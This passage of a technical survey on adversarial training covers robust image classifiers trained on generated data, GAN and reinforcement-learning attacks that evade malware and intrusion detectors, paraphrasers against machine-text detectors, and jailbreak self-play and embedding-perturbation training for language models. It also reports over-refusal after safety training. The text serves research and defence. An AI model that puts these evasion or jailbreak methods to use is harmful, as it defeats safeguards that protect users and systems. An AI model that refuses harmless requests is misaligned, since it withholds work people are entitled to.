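For the settings of Wang and colleagues' best network ($N$ = 267 million, $D$ = 100 million, $F$ = 1.82), the three terms are about 0.06, 0.11 and 0.57. An infinitely large network trained on unlimited images from the same generator would therefore still have more than three quarters of the predicted loss.

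Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss into accuracy with the linear equation accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss. A loss of 0.57 gives an accuracy ceiling of about 83%. A perfect generator, with $F = 0$, would lower the remaining loss to 0.48 and raise the ceiling to about 90%.

Getting close to the ceiling would take an enormous amount of computation. The exponents imply that halving the first two terms takes more than 300 times as much computation, even if $N$ and $D$ grow in the best proportion. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, even with perfect data, reaching human accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI processors of 2024.

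The formula was also useful at a practical scale, indicating that Wang and colleagues' network was too large for the training it received. Within the same training budget, a 79-million-parameter network trained on more images reached 71.59%. With a larger budget, a WideResNet-94-16 trained on 500 million images reached 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. About 300 million of the generated images were distinct.

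#### People also misclassify some of the images

The best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the research team tried to classify those images and got about 64% right on average. If they had also correctly classified every image that the network got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the images no longer fitted their original label. In some, the attack had made the object unrecognisable. In 39% of them, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, because the attack had in effect changed the object into a different animal or vehicle. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%.

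These images undermine the usual assumption that a change of 8/255 does not alter an image's true class. Gowal and colleagues' theory depends on a version of this assumption, that realistic images from different classes always differ by more than the perturbation limit.

The match between the human score and the predicted ceiling is weaker evidence than it looks. The ceiling is extrapolated far beyond any network trained so far, and an alternative fit in the same paper gives a remaining loss of 0.52, which would put the ceiling near 87%. The human score comes from three people who viewed images designed to fool one network. They also made mistakes on the clean versions, so the attack did not cause all of their errors.

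Bartoldson and colleagues studied only WideResNets on CIFAR-10, so their formula may not apply to other architectures or datasets. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that larger models are generally more robust on ImageNet as well.

### Learning from the diffusion model's features

A diffusion model can contribute more than images. To remove noise, it has to recognise what a noisy image contains, so its internal features may be useful to a classifier. In February 2026, Huang and colleagues proposed *diffusion representation alignment*, which trains the classifier to produce similar features:

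$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{AT}} - \lambda\,\cos\!\Big(g\big(h(x+\delta)\big),\; d(x_t, t, y)\Big)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AT}}$ is the usual adversarial training loss, and $h(x+\delta)$ is the classifier's features on an adversarial example. The frozen diffusion model computes its own features $d$ from the original image with a little noise added, $x_t$, the noise level and the correct class. A small network $g$ translates between the two sets of features during training. The weight λ is 1.2.

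The classifier therefore has to produce features from an attacked image that match those from the clean image. After training, the developer discards $g$ and the diffusion model, so predictions take no extra time.

Huang and colleagues added this loss to adversarial training on generated images. The limit was 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet:

| Dataset and classifier | Generated images | Clean accuracy, without → with | AutoAttack accuracy, without → with |
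|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% → 93.17% | 67.31% → 67.86% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35% → 95.13% | 71.31% → 72.03% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 68.34% → 69.85% | 35.72% → 36.27% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/2 | 1 million | 68.53% → 69.95% | 36.52% → 37.43% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.40% → 76.30% | 54.34% → 56.42% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 74.67% → 76.86% | 54.88% → 55.53% |

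The ViT models are vision transformers, which split an image into patches. The gains are small but consistent, and most are much larger than the variation between runs. Clean accuracy also improves, which is unusual for a method that increases robustness. Training takes about 4% longer on CIFAR and 13% longer on ImageNet.

Alignment helps more when data is scarce. Without generated images, it raised the robustness of a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 from 55.27% to 57.71%. With a million generated images, 400 epochs with alignment gave about the same robustness as 800 without it (64.09% and 63.96%).

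As a control, Huang and colleagues trained a network of the same design as the diffusion model to classify noisy images, then used its features as the alignment target. With a million generated images, robust accuracy was 62.62%, lower than the 63.35% without alignment. Training on noisy images is therefore not enough to produce useful features, and learning to remove the noise seems to matter.

#### The leading results

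In December 2025, Siedel and colleagues reported that all the top adversarially robust models on RobustBench used generated data. Bartoldson and colleagues achieved 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2024, which is still higher than Huang and colleagues' best result of 72.03%, although Huang's classifier trained on far fewer images and had higher clean accuracy. In the six years after AutoAttack appeared, the best CIFAR-10 networks went from well under 60% without extra data to over 70%, but they still misclassify more than a quarter of attacked images.

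### What the strongest models cost

The number of forward-backward passes shows how much more training these results take. Wang and colleagues trained their best network for 2,000 epochs of 50,000 images, so it processed 100 million images. Each image needs ten passes for the PGD attack and two for the TRADES update, one on the clean version and one on the perturbed version. That comes to

$$2{,}000 \times 50{,}000 \times (10 + 2) = 1.2 \text{ billion passes}$$

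A 100-epoch run of 7-step PGD training on the real images needs 40 million passes, so this run needs 30 times as many. Each pass also takes more computation because the network is large.

| Training | Images processed | Passes per image | Total passes | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-step PGD, 100 epochs, real images only | 5 million | 8 | 40 million | – |
| Gowal and colleagues, DDPM images | 100 million | 12 | 1.2 billion | 66.10% |
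| Wang and colleagues, EDM images | 100 million | 12 | 1.2 billion | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, three generators | 500 million | 12 | 6 billion | 73.71% |

Bartoldson and colleagues count the computation more precisely. A pass that computes only the input gradient takes about as much computation as two forward passes, and one that computes weight gradients takes about as much as three. Each image needs ten passes of the first kind, two of the second and one more forward pass to prepare the attack, the equivalent of 10 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 1 = 27 forward passes. Ordinary training takes the equivalent of three, so this kind of adversarial training takes nine times as much computation.

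With a one-step attack, the same method would give about nine instead of 27. In the table, all the CIFAR-10 results with generated images used ten-step attacks.

Wang and colleagues report 9.93 minutes per epoch for their largest network on eight A100s, which are data-centre processors, so the full run took about 331 hours, or 2,650 processor-hours. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* that adversarial training of a small ResNet-18 takes more than 20 hours on one V100, an older processor, while ordinary training takes one hour.

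Generating the images takes much less time than training the classifier on them. EDM took 5.37 hours on four A100s to generate 5 million images with ten denoising steps, so 50 million images with 20 steps should take about 110 hours, or 440 processor-hours. That is about a sixth of the classifier's training time. This estimate excludes training EDM itself, but for CIFAR-10 Wang and colleagues could download a trained model, and other researchers can reuse their images.

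ImageNet training can take less compute than this. Huang and colleagues trained for 100 epochs at about 20 minutes each on four H100s, or roughly 130 processor-hours. They used a 3-step attack and started from networks that others had trained on large image collections, which saved them most of the training.

### Where the improvement comes from if the data is not new

A generator's images depend only on its training data, its design and random numbers. If it learned from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, its images cannot add information about what cats or trucks look like, however many it produces. One might therefore doubt that training on them could help.

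Generated images can help because the classifier doesn't extract everything useful from the original photographs, as robust overfitting shows. A network can fit 50,000 images one by one, but it processes each of 50 million generated images only once or twice, so it has to learn something that applies more widely. Wang and colleagues found that adding generated images lowered accuracy on the training set and raised it on the test set, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

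Classifiers can do almost as well without real images in their own training set. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one network entirely on generated images, and it reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. Real images still influenced the network indirectly, because the generator had been trained on them.

Gradient masking is also unlikely to explain the improvement, because certified accuracy, which no attack can lower, rose too. Sehwag and colleagues measured it with randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 limit of 110/255. It rose from 58.6% to 66.2% with 10 million generated images. Adding 500,000 real photographs had given 63.8%.

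Generated images improve robustness much more when the generator has been trained on additional real images. On Tiny ImageNet, a WideResNet-28-10 had 21.56% robust accuracy without generated images. Wang and colleagues raised this to 23.40% with a million images from a diffusion model trained only on Tiny ImageNet, and to 31.30% with the same number from a model trained on all of ImageNet, which has more than ten times as many photographs. Much of the improvement in results that use such a generator, including those of Gowal and colleagues on Tiny ImageNet, therefore comes from the extra photographs.

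Researchers disagree about which property of the generated images matters most. Wang et al. and Bartoldson et al. emphasise realism. Huang et al. doubt that realism is the main factor and point to earlier work showing that diffusion images are easier to classify than real ones. They also measured how many independent directions in a network's features were needed to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. Adding generated images reduced the number from 14 to 11. Alignment without generated images raised the number to 42 but also improved robustness. Relying on fewer directions therefore cannot fully explain the gains in robustness, and the two uses of a diffusion model seem to help in different ways.

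## 2017–2026: Generated attacks for security detectors and language models

Attackers have strong reasons to fool malware detectors, network monitors and the safety filters of language models, so adversarial training should be especially useful there. But the methods used for images do not carry over directly. A typical malware detector represents a program as a list of ones and zeros, each recording whether the program has some feature, such as a call to a particular system function. An attacker can switch a feature on or off but cannot change it by a fraction such as 8/255.

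The altered input also has to keep working. Many attacks only add features, because adding a harmless call usually does no damage, while deleting the call that writes files may break a piece of malware. Even then, the new list of features may not match any program that someone could build. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) discusses this difficulty, usually called the inverse mapping problem.

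Network traffic has similar constraints, and ignoring them distorts the results. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that up to 80.3% of the adversarial examples from existing methods were not valid traffic. Enforcing the constraints reduced the measured severity of most attacks by 52% to 99.8%.

Many security detectors are also decision trees or random forests, whose output changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. An attacker can get around this by training a neural network to imitate the detector, or by learning from trial and error which changes evade detection.

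### Attacks through a substitute model

*Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) introduced MalGAN, which uses a substitute detector. The attacker knows only which features the target detector uses and what verdict it gives on any program.

MalGAN's generator receives the malware's features $m$, which record the use of 160 system functions, and ten random numbers $z$. It outputs 160 numbers $o$ between 0 and 1. Rounding these to 0 or 1 gives $o'$, and the altered malware has every feature that is present in either list:

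$$m' = m \;\text{OR}\; o'$$

No original feature disappears. Rounding would block the gradient, so the generator trains on a smooth version, $G(m,z) = \max(m, o)$. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The generator alters a batch of malware.
2. The target detector labels the altered malware and a batch of harmless programs.
3. The substitute $D$ trains to reproduce those labels, whether or not they are correct.
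4. The generator trains to lower the probability of malware that $D$ assigns to its output, by minimising $\mathbb{E}[\log D(G(m,z))]$.

The generators that attack image classifiers learn from the target model's gradients. MalGAN needs only the target's predicted labels, because its generator learns from the gradients of a substitute detector, $D$.

Hu and Tan tested MalGAN on 180,000 programs, about 30% of them malware. A random forest detected 95.38% of the original malware in the test set but 0.19% of the altered versions. The other five detectors did no better on the altered versions. When MalGAN and the detectors trained on separate sets of programs, the highest detection rate on altered test malware was 2.11%.

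An older method, which changes one feature at a time using a substitute detector's gradient, left the random forest detecting 90.96% of test malware. Retraining that substitute on the altered samples barely helped the attack, so MalGAN's advantage seems to come from its generator as well as from an up-to-date substitute. However, MalGAN outputs lists of features, which Hu and Tan did not turn back into working malware.

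In *IDSGAN*, Lin, Shi and Xue (2018) applied the idea to network intrusion. They used NSL-KDD, a standard dataset that describes each connection with 41 features in four groups. For a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a server with traffic, they left two groups unchanged because the attack depends on them. The generator could alter the other two groups, one describing the connection's content and the other describing recent connections to the same machine.

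The training loop is similar to MalGAN's, but the discriminator gives each record a score instead of a probability. It minimises the first of these losses, and the generator minimises the second:

$$L_D = \mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled normal}}[D(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled attack}}[D(s)], \qquad L_G = \mathbb{E}[D(G(M,N))]$$

Here $M$ is an attack record, $N$ is random noise, and the labels come from the target detector. The discriminator learns to give low scores to traffic that the detector accepts, and the generator learns to produce records with low scores.

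Seven detectors caught between 73% and 85% of the denial-of-service records before IDSGAN altered them, and none caught more than 1.56% afterwards. Lin and colleagues then prevented IDSGAN from altering about a dozen more features. With this restriction, a nearest-neighbour detector, which labels each record like the most similar ones in its training data, caught 70.97%, but another detector still caught only 0.62%.

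The threat therefore depends heavily on which features a real attacker can control. Lin and colleagues edited records in a dataset rather than live traffic. Some of the features they changed are statistics over the last 100 connections, which an attacker could influence only indirectly. *NetDiffuser* (2026) generates the traffic with a diffusion model and enforces network-specific constraints.

### Retraining detectors on generated samples

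To defend the random forest, Hu and Tan added MalGAN's samples to its training data, and it then detected 100% of them. They then retrained MalGAN against the new detector, and detection dropped to zero within one epoch. They repeated the cycle ten times with the same result.

In the experiments, the side that trained last won. In practice, that is usually the attacker, because an antivirus company has to collect and label enough new malware before it can retrain, while the attacker only needs a copy of the updated detector.

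Hoang, Pham and Bui (2025), in *Mal-D2GAN*, repeated the experiment on 20,000 samples with three generators: MalGAN, a variant called Mal-LSGAN, and their own design, which adds a second discriminator. Five retrained detectors again caught every existing sample. These are their detection rates after each generator had retrained too:

| Detector | MalGAN | Mal-LSGAN | Mal-D2GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
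| Random forest | 16.96% | 100% | 0.29% |
| Decision tree | 36.90% | 20.07% | 0.88% |
| AdaBoost | 20.72% | 14.37% | 0.00% |
| Gradient boosting | 43.61% | 100% | 0.00% |
| Nearest neighbours | 87.29% | 11.14% | 14.66% |

No detector withstood all three generators. The random forest would look perfectly robust if tested only with Mal-LSGAN. MalGAN was also much weaker than in Hu and Tan's experiments, possibly because Hoang and colleagues trained for 20 epochs rather than up to 100 and had far fewer programs. A defender who tests with a poorly trained generator will overestimate the detector's robustness.

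Neither group reported the false alarm rate after retraining. A detection rate of 100% means little without it, because a detector that labelled every program as malware would also reach 100%. *IoT-based Android Malware Detection Using Graph Neural Network With Adversarial Defense* (2025) does report that a graph-based detector's overall accuracy fell only slightly after retraining on generated malware.

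#### Higher detection, unclear protection

Two studies from 2026 report large gains for intrusion detectors. Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, combined seven classifiers with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct normal traffic and flags anything it reconstructs badly. They then added training samples from a GAN and from FGSM. Detection rates changed as follows:

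| System | NSL-KDD | UNSW-NB15 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers only | 72.42% | 86.05% |
| With autoencoder | 77.80% | 86.23% |
| With adversarial training | 90.29% | 99.78% |
| With both | 92.99% | 99.97% |

Adversarial training accounts for most of the improvement, but the improvement seems to come with more false alarms, which Soltani and colleagues do not report directly. On unaltered UNSW-NB15 traffic, they report a detection rate of about 99% and an accuracy of 77.71%. If both figures describe the same system and test set, the system mislabels about 22% of all records. Missed attacks can account for only about one percentage point of that, so the rest must be false alarms, which means the system flags more than a fifth of harmless traffic.

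A simpler detector, a nearest-neighbour classifier with no adversarial training, did better overall on this dataset. Its F1 score on traffic from both attacks was 82.86%, compared with 78.64% for the complete system. F1 combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

Soltani and colleagues describe training the detector on one type of attack and testing it on the other, but they do not report the results of this test separately or give any training times.

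The second study uses one generator for both training and testing. Basuki and Kurniasih (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking GAN-Augmented TabTransformer for Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection*, trained a GAN to produce examples of three rare attack types, close to the boundary between real and generated samples. They added about 14,700 of these to 645,000 training records and tested five classifiers on further samples. Every classifier had an F1 score of zero on generated samples when trained without the added data, but did at least as well on generated attacks as on real ones when trained with it.

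That result shows how easily a classifier can learn to recognise one generator's output. The GAN had only 29 real examples of infiltration attacks to learn from, and by Basuki and Kurniasih's own measure its samples were nothing like real infiltration, yet the classifiers learned to detect them. When the main classifier, TabTransformer, trained instead on slightly noisy copies of the real infiltration records, it missed every infiltration sample from the GAN.

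Training on GAN samples also made a decision tree much less stable. Small random changes caused it to flag 11.13% of harmless traffic as attacks before the extra training and 49.09% after it. For TabTransformer, the figure rose only from 2.39% to 2.92%. Basuki and Kurniasih list testing with an independent generator or a standard attack as future work.

#### Getting enough useful samples

A defender may not be able to generate enough varied samples. *Phantomware* (2026) ran 11 attack techniques on different malware families and obtained between 2 and 155 adversarial samples per family. One technique produced 49 samples for a single family, but they were too similar to improve detection much.

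*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports repeated trouble getting malware generators to work reliably, and little success with them against stronger classifiers. Even so, training on correctly labelled adversarial samples consistently reduced evasion on both of the paper's datasets.

### Stronger attacks on hardened malware detectors

Tests of malware detectors can overstate robustness because the attacker has to round the fractional changes from a gradient attack to 0 or 1, a step that images do not require. If an attack changes many features by 0.3 each, ordinary rounding removes every change.

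Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, proposed a better rule. It ranks features by the size of their fractional change, switches them one at a time, and stops as soon as the detector calls the program harmless. They compared it with earlier rounding rules on Android malware, using the same CW attack each time:

| Detector | Attack success, best earlier rule | Attack success, new rule |
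|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 49.45% | 100% |
| Adversarial training with multi-step FGSM | 26.10% | 68.36% |
| Adversarial training with a mixture of attacks | 37.18% | 65.37% |
| PAD-SMA | 8.25% | 36.82% |

Bad rounding made even an undefended network appear to stop half the attacks. This resembles gradient masking, but the flaw is in the attack.

PAD-SMA combines adversarial training with a second network that detects adversarial inputs. In earlier tests, it kept more than 83.45% accuracy against 15 gradient attacks, even with no limit on the number of changes. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi built a new attack around their rounding rule, and it evaded PAD-SMA 94.56% of the time. The attack succeeded 36.34% of the time when it changed fewer than ten features and 89.79% of the time when it changed up to 50.

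Adversarial training still made attacks harder. Four defences that only added a detector for adversarial inputs failed more than 90% of the time against attacks that made fewer than ten changes, and always failed against attacks that made 20. Adaptive attacks exposed the same weakness in detectors of adversarial images. PAD-SMA gave extra protection, but it needed much more computation and was less accurate on harmless programs.

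These attacks changed feature lists rather than real apps, and an attack with no limit may need changes that would be impractical in a working program. McFadden and colleagues avoid much of this problem by restricting the attacker to *gadgets*, pieces of code taken from harmless apps and inserted into malware. The researchers know in advance which features each gadget adds.

#### Learning to attack by trial

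The attacker in REPLICANT is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning: it tries actions and learns from the rewards. At each step, it either adds a gadget to the app or submits the app to the detector. It loses 1 point for each addition or failed submission and earns 100 for evading the detector. An attempt has at most 100 steps, so a successful attempt always has a positive total score, which is higher when it takes fewer steps.

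The attacker practises on a substitute detector, then attacks the target detector using only the target's verdicts. Across 1,764 pairings of substitute and target, it evaded detection 78.8% of the time within 20 submissions. Simply reusing the samples that had fooled the substitute evaded the target 43.3% of the time.

For defence, McFadden and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the detector's scores and alternated the two sides for 15 rounds. In each round, a new attacker trains from scratch against the current detector, and the detector then retrains on every successful evasion collected along the way. They compared this with training against APG, an attack that greedily picks the most effective gadget for each app. The results are averages over seven types of detector:

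| Attacker used in training | Success of REPLICANT | Success of APG | F1 in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 80.4% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% | 77.3% |
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% | 74.8% |

Both attackers had full access to the hardened detectors. Training against REPLICANT protected detectors from APG better than training against APG itself, probably because REPLICANT learns and tries many different combinations of gadgets, while APG repeatedly uses the same few. This is good evidence that protection can carry over to a different attack strategy. However, F1 on ordinary apps fell by 5.6 points.

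Detectors remained vulnerable to gadgets they had not been trained on. When McFadden and colleagues trained detectors using half the gadgets, REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time with that half and 91.3% with the full set. For detectors hardened against APG, the attack success rate was slightly higher, at 96.1%. The detectors learn to ignore particular additions, but attackers can find others by taking code from more apps.

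Android apps also change over time, so detectors need regular updates. When a hardened detector was updated every month on newly labelled apps, an old REPLICANT attacker succeeded 19.4% of the time over three years. Adding one round of adversarial training to each update cut this to 0.6% and kept nearly all the benefit of the updates on ordinary apps. But those attackers had stopped learning before the test. They succeeded only 0.1% of the time against the hardened detectors without updates, while attackers trained against the finished detectors succeeded 9.9% of the time. An attacker who also updates every month would probably succeed far more often than 0.6% of the time.

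The training takes a lot of computation, though McFadden and colleagues don't report how many hours. The attacker finds fewer evasions as the detector improves, so they double the length of the attacker's training every five rounds. Over all rounds, the attackers train for 35 times as long as in the first round alone.

### Paraphrasers and detectors of machine-written text

Someone who wants to hide that a language model wrote a text can have another model paraphrase it. *RADAR* (2023) trains a detector against such a paraphraser, using three language models:

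1. The *target* model, whose writing the detector should recognise, continues passages from a collection of human text. This produces a matching collection of machine text.
2. The paraphraser rewrites the machine text and learns to make the detector mistake it for human writing.
3. The detector trains on the human text, the original machine text and the paraphrases, and learns to separate the first from the other two.

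The last two steps then repeat. The paraphraser serves the same purpose as MalGAN's generator. Because words are discrete, it learns by using the detector's scores as rewards instead of from a gradient passed back through the text. Including the original machine text in the third step keeps the detector from specialising in paraphrases and missing unaltered text.

RADAR measures detection with AUC, which scores how well the detector ranks texts but does not give the rate of false accusations at the threshold someone would use in practice. For a school or publisher, that rate matters more than average performance. A fair test of robustness would also need a paraphraser that was not used in training, since the malware results show how closely a detector can adapt to one opponent.

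### Training attackers and defenders for language models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets around this training. Adversarial training teaches the model to refuse example jailbreaks, but a fixed collection of examples soon goes out of date.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trains an attacker and a defender together. In its method, Self-RedTeam, the attacker rewrites requests to get a harmful answer, the defender responds, and both learn from the outcome. The paper compares this with training only the attacker or only the defender.

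Training both the attacker and the defender gave slower progress than training only the defender, but produced substantially more robust models. When only the defender was trained, it quickly became almost perfectly harmless on the attacks it trained on, but this did not generalise to other benchmarks. When only the attacker was trained, its success rate stayed high, but many of its rewrites changed the original request into a different one, much as modified malware can evade detection because it no longer works.

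A model can also become safe by refusing too much. Two versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters refused about half of all harmless requests after self-play without hidden reasoning, meaning reasoning before each move that the opponent could not see. Adding hidden reasoning reduced these refusals. It had a much smaller effect on Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from a different family, which answered 94.8% of harmless requests without it and 96.9% with it. A low attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the refusal rate on harmless requests.

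Self-play also slows training, because the model must generate a complete attack and a complete reply before it can learn from either.

#### Training a separate filter

A developer can leave the main model unchanged and put a smaller filter in front of it. DuoGuard, introduced in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025), is a filter trained together with a generator that writes harmful and harmless examples in several languages. According to *MrGuard* (2025), reinforcement learning updates the filter and the generator in turn. The generator is meant to produce examples that are hard for the filter to classify, particularly in languages with little safety data.

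DuoGuard's average F1 score in English, French, Spanish and German was more than 10% higher than that of LlamaGuard3, a filter with 8 billion parameters. It took 16.47 milliseconds per input, compared with 58.88 milliseconds for LlamaGuard3. DuoGuard's three versions had between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Their F1 scores ranged from 71.3% to 76.2% across the four languages, so even the best one made many mistakes.

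The reported speed is for running the filter, not for training it with the generator. The F1 scores come from six existing benchmarks, whose prompts do not adapt to DuoGuard. The scores are good evidence that the generated data helps a small filter recognise harmful requests, but weaker evidence of how well it would resist someone who keeps rewriting a request until it passes.

### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

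Finding jailbreaks by changing words takes a lot of computation. Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token addition to a prompt has about 640,000 possible single-token changes, and the gradient only roughly predicts which will work. The attacker has to test many candidates, then repeat the search after each change.

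But a language model first converts every token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers. A trainer can perturb these numbers by following the gradient, as PGD does with pixels. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass. The perturbed embeddings usually do not correspond to any real text, so someone who can only type a prompt could not use them, but a defender can still train on them.

Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, estimate that this makes attacks orders of magnitude more efficient to compute. Their method, CAT, combines two losses. In simplified form, with $e(x)$ for the embeddings of prompt $x$ and $y$ for the desired reply, it minimises

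$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, e(x)+\delta, y)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\big[L(\theta, e(x), y)\big]$$

The first term trains the model to respond safely even when an attack perturbs the embeddings. The second term keeps the model useful on ordinary requests, which should limit over-refusal. Another method, CAPO, trains the model on preferences between replies and does not need the data for ordinary requests.

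Xhonneux and colleagues found that this training can protect a model against attacks that change the words of a prompt, even though the attacks used in training change only embeddings. This difference makes the test harder than the one most of the retrained malware detectors faced.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) partly explains why training on perturbed embeddings helps against attacks on the input. For a simplified language model, it derives an upper bound on the error under such attacks and shows that training with larger embedding perturbations lowers the bound. Real language models are far more complicated, so the result supports the approach but does not guarantee that it works on them. The paper also derives an improved version of continuous adversarial training and tests it on six language models against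 six kinds of jailbreak.

Another theoretical result concerns attacks that add text to the end of a prompt. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it as showing that training on additions of one length can protect against additions whose length grows with the square of the training length. Training on short attacks, which take less computation to find, could therefore protect against much longer ones.

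Other researchers perturb the model's intermediate layers instead of its embeddings, according to *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026). MixAT (2025) adds some attacks on real tokens to embedding-based training. It takes about as long as CAT or CAPO but is more robust, which suggests that embedding perturbations alone miss some attacks that people can type.
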